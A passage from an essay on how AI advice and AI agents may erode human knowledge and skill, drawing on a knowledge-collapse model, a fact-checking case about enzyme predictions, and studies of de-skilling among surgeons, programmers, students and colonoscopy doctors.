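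In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and his MIT colleagues Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) model how such a decline could reinforce itself. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for instance, needs to know both medicine and the patient. Doctors who study their own patients also add a little to the general knowledge of medicine, but they don't consider this benefit to others when deciding how hard to study. An AI that gives good advice about each patient reduces their reason to study, so general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks.

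A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how the collapse happens. Suppose 100 doctors study, each adding one unit a year to shared knowledge, and a tenth of the stock goes out of date every year. The stock settles at 1,000 units. Studying is more useful when there is more general knowledge to combine it with, so let the benefit to each doctor equal the stock, and let the effort of studying equal 400. If AI advice provides half of the benefit, studying still adds 500, and doctors continue. If it provides 70 per cent, studying adds only 300, so everyone stops and the stock shrinks by a tenth each year. After nine years it has fallen to 387, which is less than the effort of studying, so the doctors would not start again even without the AI.

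Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that a collapse occurs only if AI advice exceeds a certain level of accuracy and people sharply cut their effort when effort becomes less valuable. Below that level of accuracy, better advice can still make society worse off in the long run. Improving how people pool what they learn always helps in the model and makes a collapse less likely.

These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured whether real professions are near such a threshold. The model assumes that people are the only source of new general knowledge, which is reasonable if Farrell and colleagues are right about AI, but not if Silver and Sutton are. AI systems that learned from experiments could keep the stock of knowledge growing while people contributed less, if their findings were published, as OpenAI published its model's 722 manuscripts. Unlike the doctors in the model, researchers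 have the job of adding to general knowledge and gain recognition for it. Knowledge collapse is therefore a greater danger in professions where new knowledge is a by-product of other work than it is in research.

### Who learns to check the work?

As long as research done by AI contains mistakes that computers cannot catch, it will need people who can recognise them. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025), by the data scientist Rachel Thomas, describes a paper that used deep learning to predict what hundreds of enzymes do. Because the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had worked on one of the genes years earlier, she saw that the prediction for it was wrong. She and her colleagues then found hundreds more errors. The original paper had 22,000 views, and the correction received only a fraction of that attention.

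Researchers acquire this kind of judgement partly through beginners' tasks, such as cleaning data, repeating an analysis or finding out why an experiment failed. AI agents are good at many of these tasks, so a supervisor may find an agent cheaper and faster than a student. The laboratory benefits immediately, but any shortage of experienced researchers would appear years later and affect everyone.

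Surgery offers a precedent. *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) compared how American hospitals taught traditional and robotic operations. In a traditional operation, the senior surgeon needed a trainee's help for hours. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon could do nearly everything alone, so many trainees mostly watched. A minority became skilled anyway, often by specialising very early or practising with little supervision, which hospitals did not officially approve of.

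Experiments with AI suggest something similar. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Some who asked the assistant for explanations did well on the test.

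The design of the tool also matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no chatbot. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without one. The version with hints largely removed this harm.

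Even experts may lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using it to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before they began using it. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the decline.

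None of these studies followed people learning to do research. AI agents that can handle most of a student's work are so new that no one who trained with them has had time to run a laboratory. Students who use these agents might learn less about each step. But they might also complete ten projects instead of two and see more of their ideas fail, which could teach them judgement sooner.

Training a researcher takes about a decade, so universities and companies have to decide how many beginners to take on before they know whether people will still need to check AI's work in the 2030s. If they train too many, some will have to find other careers, but a shortage of researchers could not be fixed quickly if AI's work still needed human review.
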